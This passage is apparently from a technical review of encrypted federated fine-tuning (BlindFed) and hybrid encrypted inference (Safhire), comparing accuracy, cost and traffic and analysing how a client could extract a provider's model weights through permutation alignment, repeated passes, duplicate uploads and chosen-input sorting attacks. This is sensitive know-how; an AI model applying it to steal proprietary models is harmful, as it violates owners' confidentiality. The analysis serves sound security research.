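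Each federated run had five clients and 50 rounds of training. Fed-ISIC2019 is already divided by centre. For the other datasets, Tastan and Nandakumar divided the images using a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting controls how unevenly the classes are spread among the clients. Every client has nearly the same mix at a setting of 100, while at 0.01 most of a class's images usually go to a single client, so a client may see only a few classes. "Pooled" in the table means one client held all the data. For Fed-ISIC2019, the table shows the runs in which the server used skin images as its auxiliary data.

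| Task and division of the data | Linear probing | BlindFed | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pooled | 92.3% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven (0.01) | 74.5% | 85.4% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, pooled | 74.8% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven (0.01) | 53.2% | 66.2% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| SVHN, pooled | 59.4% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| SVHN, very uneven (0.01) | 33.9% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
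| Fed-ISIC2019, pooled | 66.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 78.1% |
| Fed-ISIC2019, five centres | 58.6% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 67.5% |

Of these four methods, only linear probing and BlindFed keep both the data and the model private in Tastan and Nandakumar's sense. BlindFed beats linear probing in every row, by far the most on SVHN, where it closes 88% of the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning on pooled data. It closes about half of that gap on the two CIFAR tasks and 41% on the skin images.

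This is probably because ViT-Base learned from everyday photographs. CIFAR's animals and vehicles resemble those photographs, so the model's final output already separates them fairly well. House numbers look different, and a single linear layer on that output cannot reliably tell the digits apart.

Linear probing also needs only the final output, so a company could offer it under full encryption. The 33-point gain on SVHN is therefore a rough measure of how much the two parties benefit from exposing the intermediate activations. It may overstate that benefit, because BlindFed's adapter is nonlinear and, for the ten-class tasks, has about 35 times as many trained weights as linear probing. A small nonlinear network that takes only the final output as input might have achieved part of the same gain, but Tastan and Nandakumar did not test one. When they withheld about two-thirds of the block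 outputs in each pass, accuracy on pooled SVHN was 92.6%, so the adapter evidently does not need every output in every pass.

Every method does worse when the data is divided unevenly. BlindFed stays within two points of full fine-tuning on the very uneven SVHN split but falls almost 13 points behind on CIFAR-100. On the skin images divided by centre, the test closest to the hospitals' situation, it is less than a point behind.

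Increasing the number of clients reduced accuracy less. On a moderately uneven division of CIFAR-10, BlindFed's accuracy fell from 94.5% with 10 clients to 92.9% with 50, while LoRA's fell from 96.6% to 94.8%.

Small differences in these results may not mean much. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning reached 97.6% with the data spread evenly over five clients but 96.4% with the same data pooled. Dividing the data adds no information, so the amount of training probably differed between the two runs.

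### What the encryption costs

The published figures mix measurements on encrypted and unencrypted data. Tastan and Nandakumar report a latency of 15.7 milliseconds per image for BlindFed, 4% more than for linear probing. That latency, which covers both the forward and the backward pass, must have been measured on unencrypted data, because a single block takes 136 seconds under encryption.

| Measurement | Result | Type of data |
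|---|---|---|
| Encrypting one image's activations | 1.06 seconds | Encrypted |
| Decrypting them | 0.17 seconds | Encrypted |
| Size of the ciphertext | 17.33 MB | Encrypted |
| Running one block on one image | 136 seconds | Encrypted |
| One training step, per image | 15.7 milliseconds | Unencrypted |
| Graphics memory for training on CIFAR-10 | 9.08 GB | Unencrypted |

The accuracy results must also come from unencrypted runs of the rebuilt model. Twelve blocks at 136 seconds each take about 27 minutes per image, so one pass over SVHN's training images would take nearly four years on one such machine. The accuracies therefore reflect the polynomial approximations but not the errors CKKS adds. Those errors may well be small, but BlindFed's experiments do not measure how they affect training.

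The computation is light for a hospital, which spends about 15 seconds per image on encryption and decryption for all twelve blocks and uses less than 1 GB of memory. The server needs more than 22 GB of memory and about seven hours to process a batch of 16 images. If each of the 50 rounds used just one such batch, training for a single hospital would occupy the server for about 15 days.

Tastan and Nandakumar note that a server can process different clients' data in parallel, and they expect better use of graphics processors to make the processing more than ten times as fast. *MOAI* supports that expectation. When it processes many inputs together on one graphics processor, it runs all twelve layers of BERT-base under full encryption in an average of 2.36 minutes per input. BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers, the same as BlindFed's, but its inputs are shorter than BlindFed's 577 tokens.

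### How much data has to travel

Ordinary federated learning sends the model, whereas BlindFed sends encrypted activations. Tastan and Nandakumar estimate the traffic for one client as N × L × C, where N is the number of training images, L the number of blocks and C the size of one encrypted set of activations. With 12 blocks and 17.33 MB per set, this comes to about 208 MB per image. Sending ViT-Base takes 344 MB, so BlindFed needs more traffic for any client with two or more images.

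They argue that BlindFed compares better when the model is large. Sending a model with 22 billion parameters takes about 88 GB, as much traffic as BlindFed needs for some 420 images at 208 MB each. BlindFed would seem competitive for a hospital with a few hundred images of a rare disease.

But that calculation combines the size of a large model with the activations of a small one. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this size with 48 blocks. It represents an image as 256 tokens of 6,144 numbers each, so each block produces about 3.5 times as many numbers as a block of ViT-Base. If the ciphertexts grow in proportion, one image requires about 3 GB, and the two methods break even at 30 images instead of 420.

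The formula also omits the re-encrypted activations that the client sends back after each of the first eleven blocks. At 17.33 MB each, these would add 191 MB per image and nearly double the traffic. The true figure is probably higher because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, a ciphertext with more levels left is larger.

CKKS normally stores four large integers for every real number it packs. At 17.33 MB, each integer has about 78 bits, which is enough for one or two levels if a level takes 40 bits, a common choice. Tighter packing and compression might stretch that to seven. So 17.33 MB is plausible for the result the server sends at the end of a block, but not for a new ciphertext that has to support all the computation in the next block. With 28 levels and no compression, a new ciphertext would take about 250 MB per image and block. BlindFed's published results do not include the number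 of levels, so this is a rough estimate.

The formula also leaves out repeated rounds, although the parties exchange activations again in every round. The 88 GB for sending the full model likewise covers only one round, so the omission does not favour BlindFed if the alternative is to send the full model every time. But a company willing to share its model could send it once, keep it frozen, and then exchange only adapter updates of about 1 MB per round. With the 22-billion-parameter model, BlindFed would transfer more data than this for a single image used in all 50 rounds, at nearly 150 GB. The frozen model gives an image the same activations each time, so the client could in principle store them and avoid the repetition, but BlindFed's protocol does not provide for this.

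Tastan and Nandakumar call the amount of communication "a limitation, not a red flag", since they did not set out to minimise it. They describe BlindFed as a first step and say that the traffic and the server's workload must come down before anyone can use it in practice. They also want more rigorous guarantees of model privacy before companies expose valuable models to clients, and a careful analysis of clients that break the protocol. Faster hardware would make BlindFed more practical, but it would not provide those guarantees, because the hospital would still decrypt the model's activations.

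## BlindFed: what permuted batches and skipped blocks hide

A hospital that uses BlindFed decrypts each block's output and returns it as the input of the next block. Without further protection, the hospital would have matched pairs of inputs and outputs, from which it could learn the weights of every block.

Tastan and Nandakumar attribute this attack to a malicious client, but a semi-honest client can also collect the pairs, because it may keep everything it decrypts. One set of readable activations takes 6.21 MB, so the twelve sets for an image take about 75 MB, and those for a thousand images take about 75 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Even a hospital that cannot run the model could rent the hardware later and train a copy from its records.

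BlindFed has two defences, batch permutation and block sampling. Both are meant to stop the hospital from matching a block's inputs with its outputs.

### Shuffling the batch

In batch permutation, the server randomly shuffles a batch's encrypted results before sending them to the hospital. It draws a new order after every block and in every round. The hospital returns the re-encrypted results in the order it received them, and the server, which knows that order, continues with the next block. Permutation does not change the adapted model's accuracy, because the adapter processes each image separately.

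With a batch of 16, there are 16! ways to pair a block's inputs with its outputs, about 2 × 10¹³ or 2⁴⁴. A hospital that had to guess the pairing would almost certainly get it wrong, and a copy trained on the wrong pairs would not learn what the block computes.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, relied on batch permutation alone. Tastan and Nandakumar concluded there that the client "cannot use a model extraction attack" to learn anything useful if the batch is large enough. On a poster for that version, they described double-blind privacy as guaranteed throughout training. The later version claims only "some protection" for batch permutation and adds block sampling.

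### The matrix that undoes the shuffling

The adapter complicates batch permutation. At each step, the adapter adds a block's output to a running result computed from other blocks, and both must come from the same image. If the server shuffled each block's outputs differently, the hospital would add one patient's activations to another's.

The server therefore tells the hospital how each order relates to the next. Let B₁ be the batch of outputs from block 1, with one column per image, and let Π₁ be the permutation matrix that reorders those columns. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The hospital receives B₁Π₁ after block 1 and B₂Π₂ after block 2. The server also sends the relative permutation Π₁⁻¹Π₂, which converts the first order into the second, and the corresponding product for every later pair of neighbouring blocks. It also sends Π₁₂⁻¹Π₁,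 because the adapter starts with the output of block 12 and then goes to block 1.

Tastan and Nandakumar argue that these products reveal nothing about the individual permutations. Their Proposition 1 considers three permutation matrices, A, B and C, and a client that knows only A⁻¹B, B⁻¹C and C⁻¹A. Take any other permutation matrix S and replace the three matrices with SA, SB and SC. The first product becomes

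(SA)⁻¹(SB) = A⁻¹S⁻¹SB = A⁻¹B

and the other two are unchanged in the same way. Every choice of S therefore gives another solution, so a batch of n images has n! solutions.

The proof is correct, and the result is stronger than BlindFed suggests. BlindFed says an attacker would have to try all 16! combinations by brute force. A computer that checked a billion per second would finish in about six hours, but the attacker would learn nothing, because all the combinations fit the products equally well.

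However, a thief does not need the individual permutations. Consider a batch of three images, P, Q and R, and suppose each activation is a single number. The outputs of block 1 are 4 for P, 7 for Q and 9 for R. The outputs of block 2 are 5, 11 and 15. The server sends the first list in the order Q, R, P and the second in the order P, R, Q. The relative permutation is then

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
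| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

which reverses a list of three. The hospital applies it to the first list:

| What the hospital has | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of block 1, as received | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Outputs of block 1, after applying the matrix | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Outputs of block 2, as received | 5 | 15 | 11 |

The last two rows now match column by column. The hospital knows that block 2 turns 4 into 5, 9 into 15 and 7 into 11, so it can work out that this toy block computes 2x − 3. It still cannot tell which column belongs to P. There are six ways to assign the names P, Q and R to the columns, as in Proposition 1, but all six give the same three pairs.

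The general calculation takes one line:

(B₁Π₁)(Π₁⁻¹Π₂) = B₁Π₂

The right-hand side is the output of block 1 in the order of block 2. An honest hospital does this kind of alignment in every round to train its adapter, so ordinary use already produces the matched pairs.

This is an inference from the published protocol, and nobody seems to have reported carrying out such an attack on BlindFed. Withholding the matrices would be a hard way to fix the problem, because any adapter that runs on the client's machine and combines the outputs of several blocks must match the outputs that belong to the same image.

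The relative permutations supply input-output pairs for blocks 2 to 12 only. The input of block 1 never leaves the server, and the server picks each training batch at random, so the hospital does not know which of its images produced which output of block 1. When the hospital uses the finished model to classify new images, it can match each image to its block 1 output by submitting one image at a time, because a batch of one has only one possible order. The protocol sets no minimum batch size for classification.

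For language models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that reordering whole vectors does not count as a defence in earlier designs, and that a client can often get around the reordering by submitting a single token.

### Skipping blocks

Tastan and Nandakumar added block sampling to address a different weakness. A transformer block changes its input only moderately, so an image's activations after one block tend to resemble its activations after the next. A client could therefore match the two sets by similarity, without help from the server.

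BlindFed illustrates this with heat maps for a batch of eight images, which print the distance between every output of one block and every output of another. It reports no success rates, so the table gives rates calculated from the printed distances for two ways of pairing the outputs. The first goes row by row and takes the nearest output for each image. The second chooses the pairing of the whole batch with the smallest total distance, which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds quickly.

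| Blocks compared | Correct pairs by nearest output | Correct pairs by smallest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 11 and 12 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 9 and 12 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Similarity alone recovers every pair between neighbouring blocks. Tastan and Nandakumar conclude that similarity is negligible once at least one block lies in between. The nearest-output column seems to support them, but for blocks 1 and 3 that method could match at most one image correctly, because the same output is nearest to all eight. The smallest-total method uses each output only once and finds five of the eight pairs, when random guessing would find one on average. The three correct pairs for blocks 9 and 12 could easily be luck. One batch of eight is too small to show how fast the similarity fades, and matching would be harder in a batch of 16.

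Because neighbours are similar, the server never shows the hospital two blocks in a row. In each pass, it shows block 1, and any block that follows a skipped one, with probability one half. A pass might show blocks 2, 5, 7 and 11, for example.

Let p_ℓ be the probability that the server shows block ℓ. It can show the block only if it skipped the one before, so

p_ℓ = ½(1 − p_{ℓ−1}), with p₁ = ½

The first few values are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and they quickly approach 1/3, the solution of p = ½(1 − p). On average, the server shows just over four of the twelve blocks in a pass.

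The server still needs the hospital to re-encrypt the skipped blocks' outputs to restore the levels, so it first masks them with random noise. If an activation is 2.4 and the mask is 731.6, the hospital decrypts 734.0, re-encrypts it and returns it. The server then subtracts 731.6. For training, the hospital treats the skipped block's output as zero.

The masked outputs still travel in both directions, so block sampling saves no traffic, although Tastan and Nandakumar suggest elsewhere in the paper that it does. They also do not say how large the masks are. A mask has to be much larger than the activation to hide it, especially if the same image passes through many times. If each pass uses a new mask centred on zero, averaging 50 passes of one image would cut the noise to about a seventh.

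Block sampling has little effect on accuracy. The largest loss in the experiments was 0.7 percentage points, on CIFAR-100. On the skin images divided among five centres, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.3%. Tastan and Nandakumar suggest that the missing values sometimes make the adapter more robust.

As a defence, however, block sampling addresses a problem that the relative permutations have already made irrelevant. Comparing the outputs of two blocks can reveal at most how their orders relate, and the server sends that information anyway. It has to do so even when it skips blocks, since the adapter still combines the outputs it does receive. If the server shows blocks 1 and 3, the hospital can multiply the matrices it has:

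(Π₁⁻¹Π₂)(Π₂⁻¹Π₃) = Π₁⁻¹Π₃

This lines up the outputs of block 1 with those of block 3. Block sampling does make each pair cover at least two blocks. About half of the gaps between shown blocks are two blocks long, a quarter are three, and the average is three. A thief who wants only a functional copy could train a separate network to imitate each stretch, but a longer stretch is harder to imitate than a single block.

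### Joining two passes of the same image

A hospital that collects activations over many rounds can probably isolate single blocks, because the frozen model gives an image the same activations in every round, apart from small CKKS errors.

Suppose the server picks an image in round 5 and again in round 19, and each activation is again a single number:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
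| Round 5 | 4.0 | masked | 7.2 | masked |
| Round 19 | 4.0 | masked | masked | 1.5 |

Both passes obey the sampling rule. The hospital sees 4.0 after block 1 in both and concludes that the two rows belong to the same image. It can then pair 7.2 with 1.5, the input and output of block 4, even though the server never showed blocks 3 and 4 together. In the real system each entry consists of 443,136 numbers, so the hospital is unlikely to confuse two images.

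The hospital can join two passes directly only if the server showed at least one block in both. Under the sampling rule, the probability of this is about 79%. A third pass can also link two that have no block in common. Tastan and Nandakumar describe a variant in which the server always shows either the first or the last block, so that the adapter always has something to learn from. This makes joining easier still, because at least two of any three passes of an image must share one of those blocks.

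The hospital can join more data across rounds if its images recur more often. If the server uses one batch of 16 images in each of the 50 rounds, it processes 800 images in total, counting repeats. A hospital with 200 images would see each one four times on average. With 5,000 images, most would appear once or not at all, and the hospital would have only about 60 repeats to exploit. If every round covered the whole dataset, each image would appear 50 times.

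The paper is ambiguous about whether each image is processed more than once. Tastan and Nandakumar's traffic estimate counts each image once, which would leave no repeated passes to join, but their analysis of block sampling allows for several passes.

Like the argument about relative permutations, this is an inference from the protocol, not a reported attack. The server could counter it fairly simply by choosing the blocks to show for each image once and keeping that choice in every round. Repeated passes would then add nothing new, but the hospital would still have the pairs that cover two or more blocks. The effect on accuracy is unknown.

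### What it would take to copy a block

Matched pairs do not by themselves give the hospital the model. A block contains nonlinear steps, and the hospital sees only what enters and leaves the whole block, so it cannot write down linear equations for the weights. If a block were a single linear layer with 768 inputs, two images would normally be enough to solve for its weights, because they supply 1,154 vectors and the hospital needs 769.

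The hospital learns less about a block than a simple count of its data implies. A block of ViT-Base has about 7.1 million weights. A batch of 16 images supplies about as many output numbers, and a thousand images supply more than 400 million. But the 577 vectors of an image overlap heavily in content, skin images resemble one another, and the hospital's records may never exercise the parts of a block that respond to cars or animals.

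The hospital would therefore have to train its copy by knowledge distillation, much as the server trained its own rebuilt model. The server's retraining suggests that matching activations block by block trains such a network effectively, but the server also had the original model and could match attention scores, which the hospital never sees. BlindFed's experiments used the widely used ViT-Base as the original model, whereas a company's proprietary model would give the hospital no public weights to start from. Small errors in each copied block could also build up over twelve blocks, although the hospital could correct some of this by training the whole chain against the final activations.

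The most plausible result is a copy that works well on skin images and poorly on much else. That would be enough for a hospital that wants to stop paying for the service, but worth much less to a competitor that wants the general model.

Nobody has measured how good such a copy would be. Tastan and Nandakumar report accuracy, resource use and the heat maps, but did not try to extract the model, with or without the defences. Later work on shuffling does not fill the gap, because Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, and Li and colleagues attack channel shuffling, which reorders the entries within each activation vector. The obvious experiment would be to train a copy of one block from a hospital's records and test how closely it agrees with the original, first on skin images and then on other pictures.

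BlindFed aims to ensure that clients learn nothing about the model. A matched input and output reveal something about a block, so the protocol appears to miss that standard even with semi-honest clients. A company may accept a weaker guarantee, such as that copying the model costs more than licensing it, but BlindFed does not estimate the cost of copying.

### Duplicate and artificial images

The simplest way for a malicious client to remove some of the remaining obstacles is to fill its dataset with copies of one image. Every batch then contains 16 identical items, so their order makes no difference and any pairing is correct. This works even if the server stops sending relative permutations. The client also knows that every pass uses the same image, so it can join the passes without having to identify the image in each one. Over 50 rounds, it would almost certainly see the output of every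 block.

One image is not enough to train a copy, so a sensible attacker would upload a moderate number of images, each repeated many times. With 100 different images in equal numbers, 800 passes would show each image about eight times. The chance that a given block appears at least once in those eight passes is about 96%. The client therefore controls how often its images recur, no matter how large its dataset looks to the server.

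By submitting duplicates, the client could also get around a server that fixes which blocks it shows for each image. The server would treat two copies as separate images and choose different blocks for them, and the client could combine the results. The copies would be hard to detect because two ciphertexts of the same image look unrelated. The server could subtract one from the other under encryption, but it could not read whether the result was zero.

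A client could upload non-medical photographs or random patterns that make the activations vary more widely than skin images do, which would reduce the problem of limited data. But unusual images could push the numbers inside a block beyond the range where BlindFed's polynomials are accurate, and the copy would then learn the approximation errors along with the model. A client willing to upload false images could also alter the activations it returns, and so choose a block's input directly.

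## Safhire: shuffled channels and the recovery of sorted weights

Safhire, a hybrid system that Biswas and colleagues built for image classifiers, reorders the numbers within each image's activations, whereas BlindFed reorders only the images in a batch. Safhire only runs models that are already trained, but a client that adapts a model through hybrid inference sees the same kind of activations, so the same defence could be used during adaptation.

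Safhire's models are convolutional networks, which store a picture as a stack of grids called channels, initially red, green and blue. A convolutional layer computes each output number as a weighted sum over a small patch, usually three by three positions in every input channel, and uses the same weights across the whole picture. The first layer of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, takes patches of 27 numbers and produces 16 output channels, so its weights form a matrix with 16 rows and 27 columns. The layer is linear, so the server can compute it under encryption.

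### One round of the protocol

Safhire handles one linear layer per round:

1. The client encrypts the layer's input and sends it.
2. The server undoes the shuffle from the previous round, computes the layer, and puts the results in a new secret order.
3. The client decrypts the results, applies the nonlinear function, scales the numbers back down to small integers, and encrypts them for the next round.

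The server tells the client the size of each layer and the nonlinear functions in advance, but keeps the weights and the permutations secret.

The client can apply ReLU without knowing the order because ReLU acts on each number separately. Suppose a layer's true output is (3, −2, 5), which ReLU turns into (3, 0, 5). If the server shuffles the output and sends (5, 3, −2), the client gets (5, 3, 0), which is the right answer in the shuffled order. In symbols, ReLU(σ(y)) = σ(ReLU(y)) for any permutation σ. The scaling also works on shuffled numbers because it uses one factor for the whole layer.

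A function that compares neighbouring numbers would fail because the client no longer knows which numbers are adjacent. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several adjacent numbers, is one such function. Biswas and colleagues replaced it with averaging in their largest network, although they give speed as the reason. Averaging is linear, so the server can compute it quickly under encryption.

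Safhire does not shuffle the first layer's input, because the client supplies the image, or the last layer's output, because the client has to know which score belongs to which class.

### How much time it saves

Safhire uses a relative of the TFHE scheme and, like other hybrid systems, needs no bootstrapping. Biswas and colleagues compared it with Orion, the fully encrypted CKKS system. The table gives seconds per image on a single processor thread and a slow network connection of 1.25 MB per second, with Safhire at its fastest setting for each precision.

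| Network and images | Orion | Safhire, 8 bits | Safhire, 12 bits | Safhire, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 867 | 114 | 131 | 189 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 1,254 | 452 | 521 | 739 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 10,820 | 3,164 | 3,739 | 5,298 |

The largest speedup, 7.6 times, is for the smallest network at 8-bit precision, meaning that each layer adds up its results in 8-bit integers. Biswas and colleagues report accuracy only at 12 and 16 bits, not at 8. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 89.6% at 12 bits and 90.0% at 16, against 91.7% for Orion. On ImageNet, it is 49.5% at 12 bits and 70.2% at 16. At 16 bits, Safhire is between 2.0 and 4.6 times as fast as Orion on the networks where it loses little accuracy, and 1.7 times as fast on Tiny-ImageNet, where it is about four points less accurate.

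Part of Safhire's speed comes from additional encrypted versions of the input that the client can upload to reduce the server's work when it packs the results into ciphertexts. For ResNet-20 at 16 bits, this raises the upload from 4.2 to 83.9 MB. The client's own computation takes only 0.3 to 5.7 seconds per image for ResNet-18.

Faster bootstrapping would shrink Safhire's lead. If bootstrapping takes 63% to 82% of Orion's time, eliminating that time would make Orion 2.7 to 5.6 times as fast, enough to roughly match or beat Safhire on the two larger networks. Safhire would still have the advantage of computing the nonlinear functions exactly.

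### The case for shuffling

Biswas and colleagues allow for malicious clients, so they must address the attack that recovers a layer's parameters with d + 1 queries. They argue that shuffling prevents it.

Safhire concedes that a client can learn the values of the weights in the first layer, but not their positions. To put them in order, the client would have to guess the permutation. With 512 outputs, as in the widest layers of ResNet-18, there are 512! possibilities, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

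Biswas and colleagues make a stronger claim about the later layers, where the server also reorders the client's input before using it, so the client cannot target a particular column of the weight matrix. They conclude that the client sees only "unordered mixtures" of columns and can learn no more than a histogram of how often each value occurs in the whole matrix. They add a theorem from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output can reveal, to give the argument a formal basis.

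The claim about mixtures is wrong for the simplest query, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The vector still has a single 1 after any reordering, so the server returns one unmixed column of the matrix plus the bias. The client does not know which column it is.

### Rounding, then sorting

Kim and Lee turned this into an attack, which they posted in July 2026 and published at ESORICS, a European computer security conference. The attack removes Safhire's two sources of uncertainty, the noise and the permutation, one after the other.

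Decryption is reliable only while the noise stays below γ/2, where γ is the spacing between message positions. Safhire's settings are chosen to keep the noise below this limit, so the rounding step in decryption removes it and gives the client the exact result.

Sorting then removes the effect of the permutation, because the sorted list is the same whatever order the server uses. For example, 4 and −1 in increasing order are always −1 and 4, whichever arrives first.

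The small layer from earlier illustrates the whole procedure. Its weight matrix W has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 5), its bias b is (1, −2), and the spacing is 1.

| Vector the client sends | True output | Shuffled, with noise | Rounded | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, −2) | (−1.7, 0.8) | (−2, 1) | −2, 1 |
| (1, 0) | (4, −1) | (4.3, −1.2) | (4, −1) | −1, 4 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 3) | (2.9, 3.4) | (3, 3) | 3, 3 |

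The client now has the sorted bias and, for each column, the sorted values of that column plus the bias. In general this takes d + 1 queries, one for the bias and one for each of the d columns. Many convolutional layers have no bias, and in those layers d queries directly give the sorted weights of every column.

Kim and Lee also prove that a client needs at least d queries. If it sends only d − 1 vectors, some direction in the input space is orthogonal to all of them. Two matrices that differ only in that direction would produce the same outputs for all of the client's queries.

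In later layers the client gets the same lists without knowing which column each belongs to. If the server keeps one input order throughout, the d single-1 vectors reach every column exactly once. If it draws a new order for each query, some columns come up repeatedly before others appear at all. The client then needs at most about d(ln d + c) queries to see every column with probability at least 1 − e^(−c). For the widest layer of ResNet-20, with 576 inputs, that is about 5,400 queries for a 95% chance, compared with 577 for a fixed order. In Kim and Lee's simulations the attack needed 58% to 87% of the queries given by the formula. Changing the order of the outputs doesn't add any queries, because the client sorts them anyway.

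The attack needs freely chosen inputs. A semi-honest client cannot carry out these queries because it sends real pictures and their activations, which almost never consist of a single 1. However, Safhire was designed to resist clients that can choose their inputs freely.

### What the sorted lists leave out

The sorted columns do not determine the weight matrix, and Kim and Lee do not claim to rebuild it. In the example, the client knows that the bias values are −2 and 1 and that the first column plus the bias gives −1 and 4. The weights in that column could be 1 and 3, or they could be 6 and −2. Even without a bias, the client would not know which entries in different columns belong to the same row. For the 16-by-27 first layer of ResNet-20, if no column contains the same value twice, about 10³⁴⁶ different matrices fit the sorted columns, counting matrices that differ only in row order as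 one.

A client could sometimes learn more about the weights by also sending each vector doubled, a probe that Biswas and colleagues describe. In the example, (2, 0) returns 7 and 0 in some order. If a row has bias b and weight a, its three answers are b, b + a and b + 2a, which are equally spaced. The only equally spaced run starting from the bias 1 is 1, 4, 7, so that row's weight is 3. The only one starting from −2 is −2, −1, 0, so that row's weight is 1. For the second column, (0, 2) returns 5 and 8, and the same reasoning gives a weight of 2 for the row with bias 1 and 5 for the row with bias −2.

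The client has recovered the rows (3, 2) and (1, 5), each with its bias, from five queries, but it doesn't know the order of the rows. It uses the bias values to match entries across columns, so this works best when every row has a different bias. A wide layer may need further probes, such as tripled vectors, to rule out coincidental matches.

Any of the 512! possible row orders for the first layer would work equally well for an attacker who can match it to the next layer, though Biswas and colleagues treat the missing order as what keeps the first layer secret. Matching the layers is a separate problem, which researchers have since solved for some transformers.

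The client would not have to solve it if all its queries were shuffled the same way. Safhire derives its permutations from a session identifier and the round number, which Kim and Lee take to mean that a permutation stays fixed during a session and that the client can send all its queries within one session. The answers to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then arrive in the same order, and the client could subtract them as if they had not been shuffled. This would give it the weight matrix with its rows reordered. The next layer's columns would appear in the matching order, because the server undoes the same permutation there. Together, these matrices would form a network that computes the same function as the original.

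This follows from the protocol as Kim and Lee read it, though their attack does not exploit a fixed permutation, because it sorts the answers even when the permutation is fixed. The server can easily prevent this by drawing new permutations each time an image passes through the network. That leaves an attacker with only the sorted lists and the doubled probes.

### Tests on encrypted and simulated networks

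Kim and Lee trained a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights and ran the attack on all 21 of its convolutional layers, using real TFHE encryption. The attack took between 17 and 577 queries per layer, for a total of 5,712. They did this once with a fixed permutation and once with a new one for every query, and recovered every sorted column without error both times.

They describe Zama's Concrete library, the encryption software in their test, as Safhire's own, but Biswas and colleagues wrote Safhire's software in Julia, so the test did not attack Safhire itself. This should matter little, because the attack depends only on correct decryption, which any usable implementation must provide.

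A second, more important difference is that Kim and Lee treat the first layer as a 16-by-27 matrix and shuffle the 16 results for one patch, whereas Safhire computes the layer for the whole picture and shuffles all 16,384 results together. A single nonzero number in the middle of a picture falls within nine overlapping patches, so the client would receive a list in which nine of the 27 columns are mixed. In the first layer, the client could probably separate them by placing the nonzero number at edges and corners, where fewer patches overlap. In later layers, it cannot choose where the nonzero number goes, and most of its lists would mix all nine positions of an input channel. The theorem still holds, because a convolution over a whole picture is also a matrix, but the lists would be coarser than those in the experiment.

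If the query counts carry over, the attack is quick. A client that may send any vector in any round can probe every layer in one pass through the network, so 577 passes would cover ResNet-20. At Safhire's 114 seconds per pass, that would take about 18 hours. If the server redraws the input orders, the attack would need 5,400 passes, which would take about a week.

The remaining tests were simulations without encryption. Kim and Lee recovered the sorted columns exactly in all 600 convolutional layers of eight networks trained on ImageNet, the largest with 58 million weights, and in the 37 linear layers of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The proof already guarantees exact recovery if the code is correct, so these runs mainly confirm that the attack is practical for large matrices. Of the five protocols that Kim and Lee examine, only Safhire meets all the conditions of their theorem, so the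 results do not show that every shuffling protocol is vulnerable.

### What a thief can do with the lists

One use is to identify the model. The norm of a column, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, does not depend on their order. For example, a column with entries 3 and 4 has norm 5 in either order. Kim and Lee used the sorted norms of the first layer's columns as a fingerprint. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random starting point, and the fingerprint distinguished all 190 pairs.

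The norms also revealed which network a fine-tuned model came from. Five of the 20 networks were each fine-tuned in three ways, from mildly to aggressively, and the 15 resulting models were compared with all 20 originals, this time using the norms from three layers. Every model was closest to its own original, but the margin shrank with more fine-tuning. After mild fine-tuning, the smallest distance between unrelated networks was 26.7 times the largest distance between a model and its original. After aggressive fine-tuning, it was only 1.59 times, so heavier retraining might hide a model's origin.

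In a larger test, Kim and Lee compared two separately trained, publicly available versions of ResNet-50 with a lightly fine-tuned copy of the first. The copy's fingerprint was about 800 times closer to the original's than to the other version's.

Knowing a model's ancestry could help someone steal it. If a company has fine-tuned a public model and keeps its origin secret, a client that recognises the parent can download it, start a copy from there, and have much less left to learn. The same test could help a model's owner show that someone else is selling a descendant of it. Both uses require the weights of the candidate parents for comparison, so the fingerprint reveals little about a model that a company trained from scratch and never released.

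Kim and Lee also tried to use the leak to train a better copy. They trained a student model by knowledge distillation on the class scores that a ResNet-20 teacher gave 5,000 images. In some runs, they also pushed the student's column norms towards the teacher's.

| What the student used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class scores only | 71.6% |
| Class scores and the teacher's column norms | 74.7% |
| Class scores and an unrelated network's column norms | 74.0% |
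| The teacher itself | 82.9% |

The teacher's norms raised the student's accuracy by 3.1 points. Norms from an independently trained network raised it by 2.4 points, and the difference is within the variation from run to run. Most of the benefit evidently came from knowing what the column norms of a well-trained ResNet-20 look like in general, which an attacker could learn by training one. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that the leaked lists help anyone copy a model's behaviour.

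### Why the privacy theorem does not protect the model

Biswas and colleagues' theorem concerns differential privacy, which limits how much the distribution of an output may change when one input replaces another. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer can hardly tell the two inputs apart. Suppose each person answering a sensitive yes-or-no survey question tells the truth with probability 73% and lies otherwise. A "yes" is then 2.7 times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Since 2.7 is about e¹, ε = 1 and δ = 0. This is called local privacy because each person randomizes their answer before anyone else sees it.

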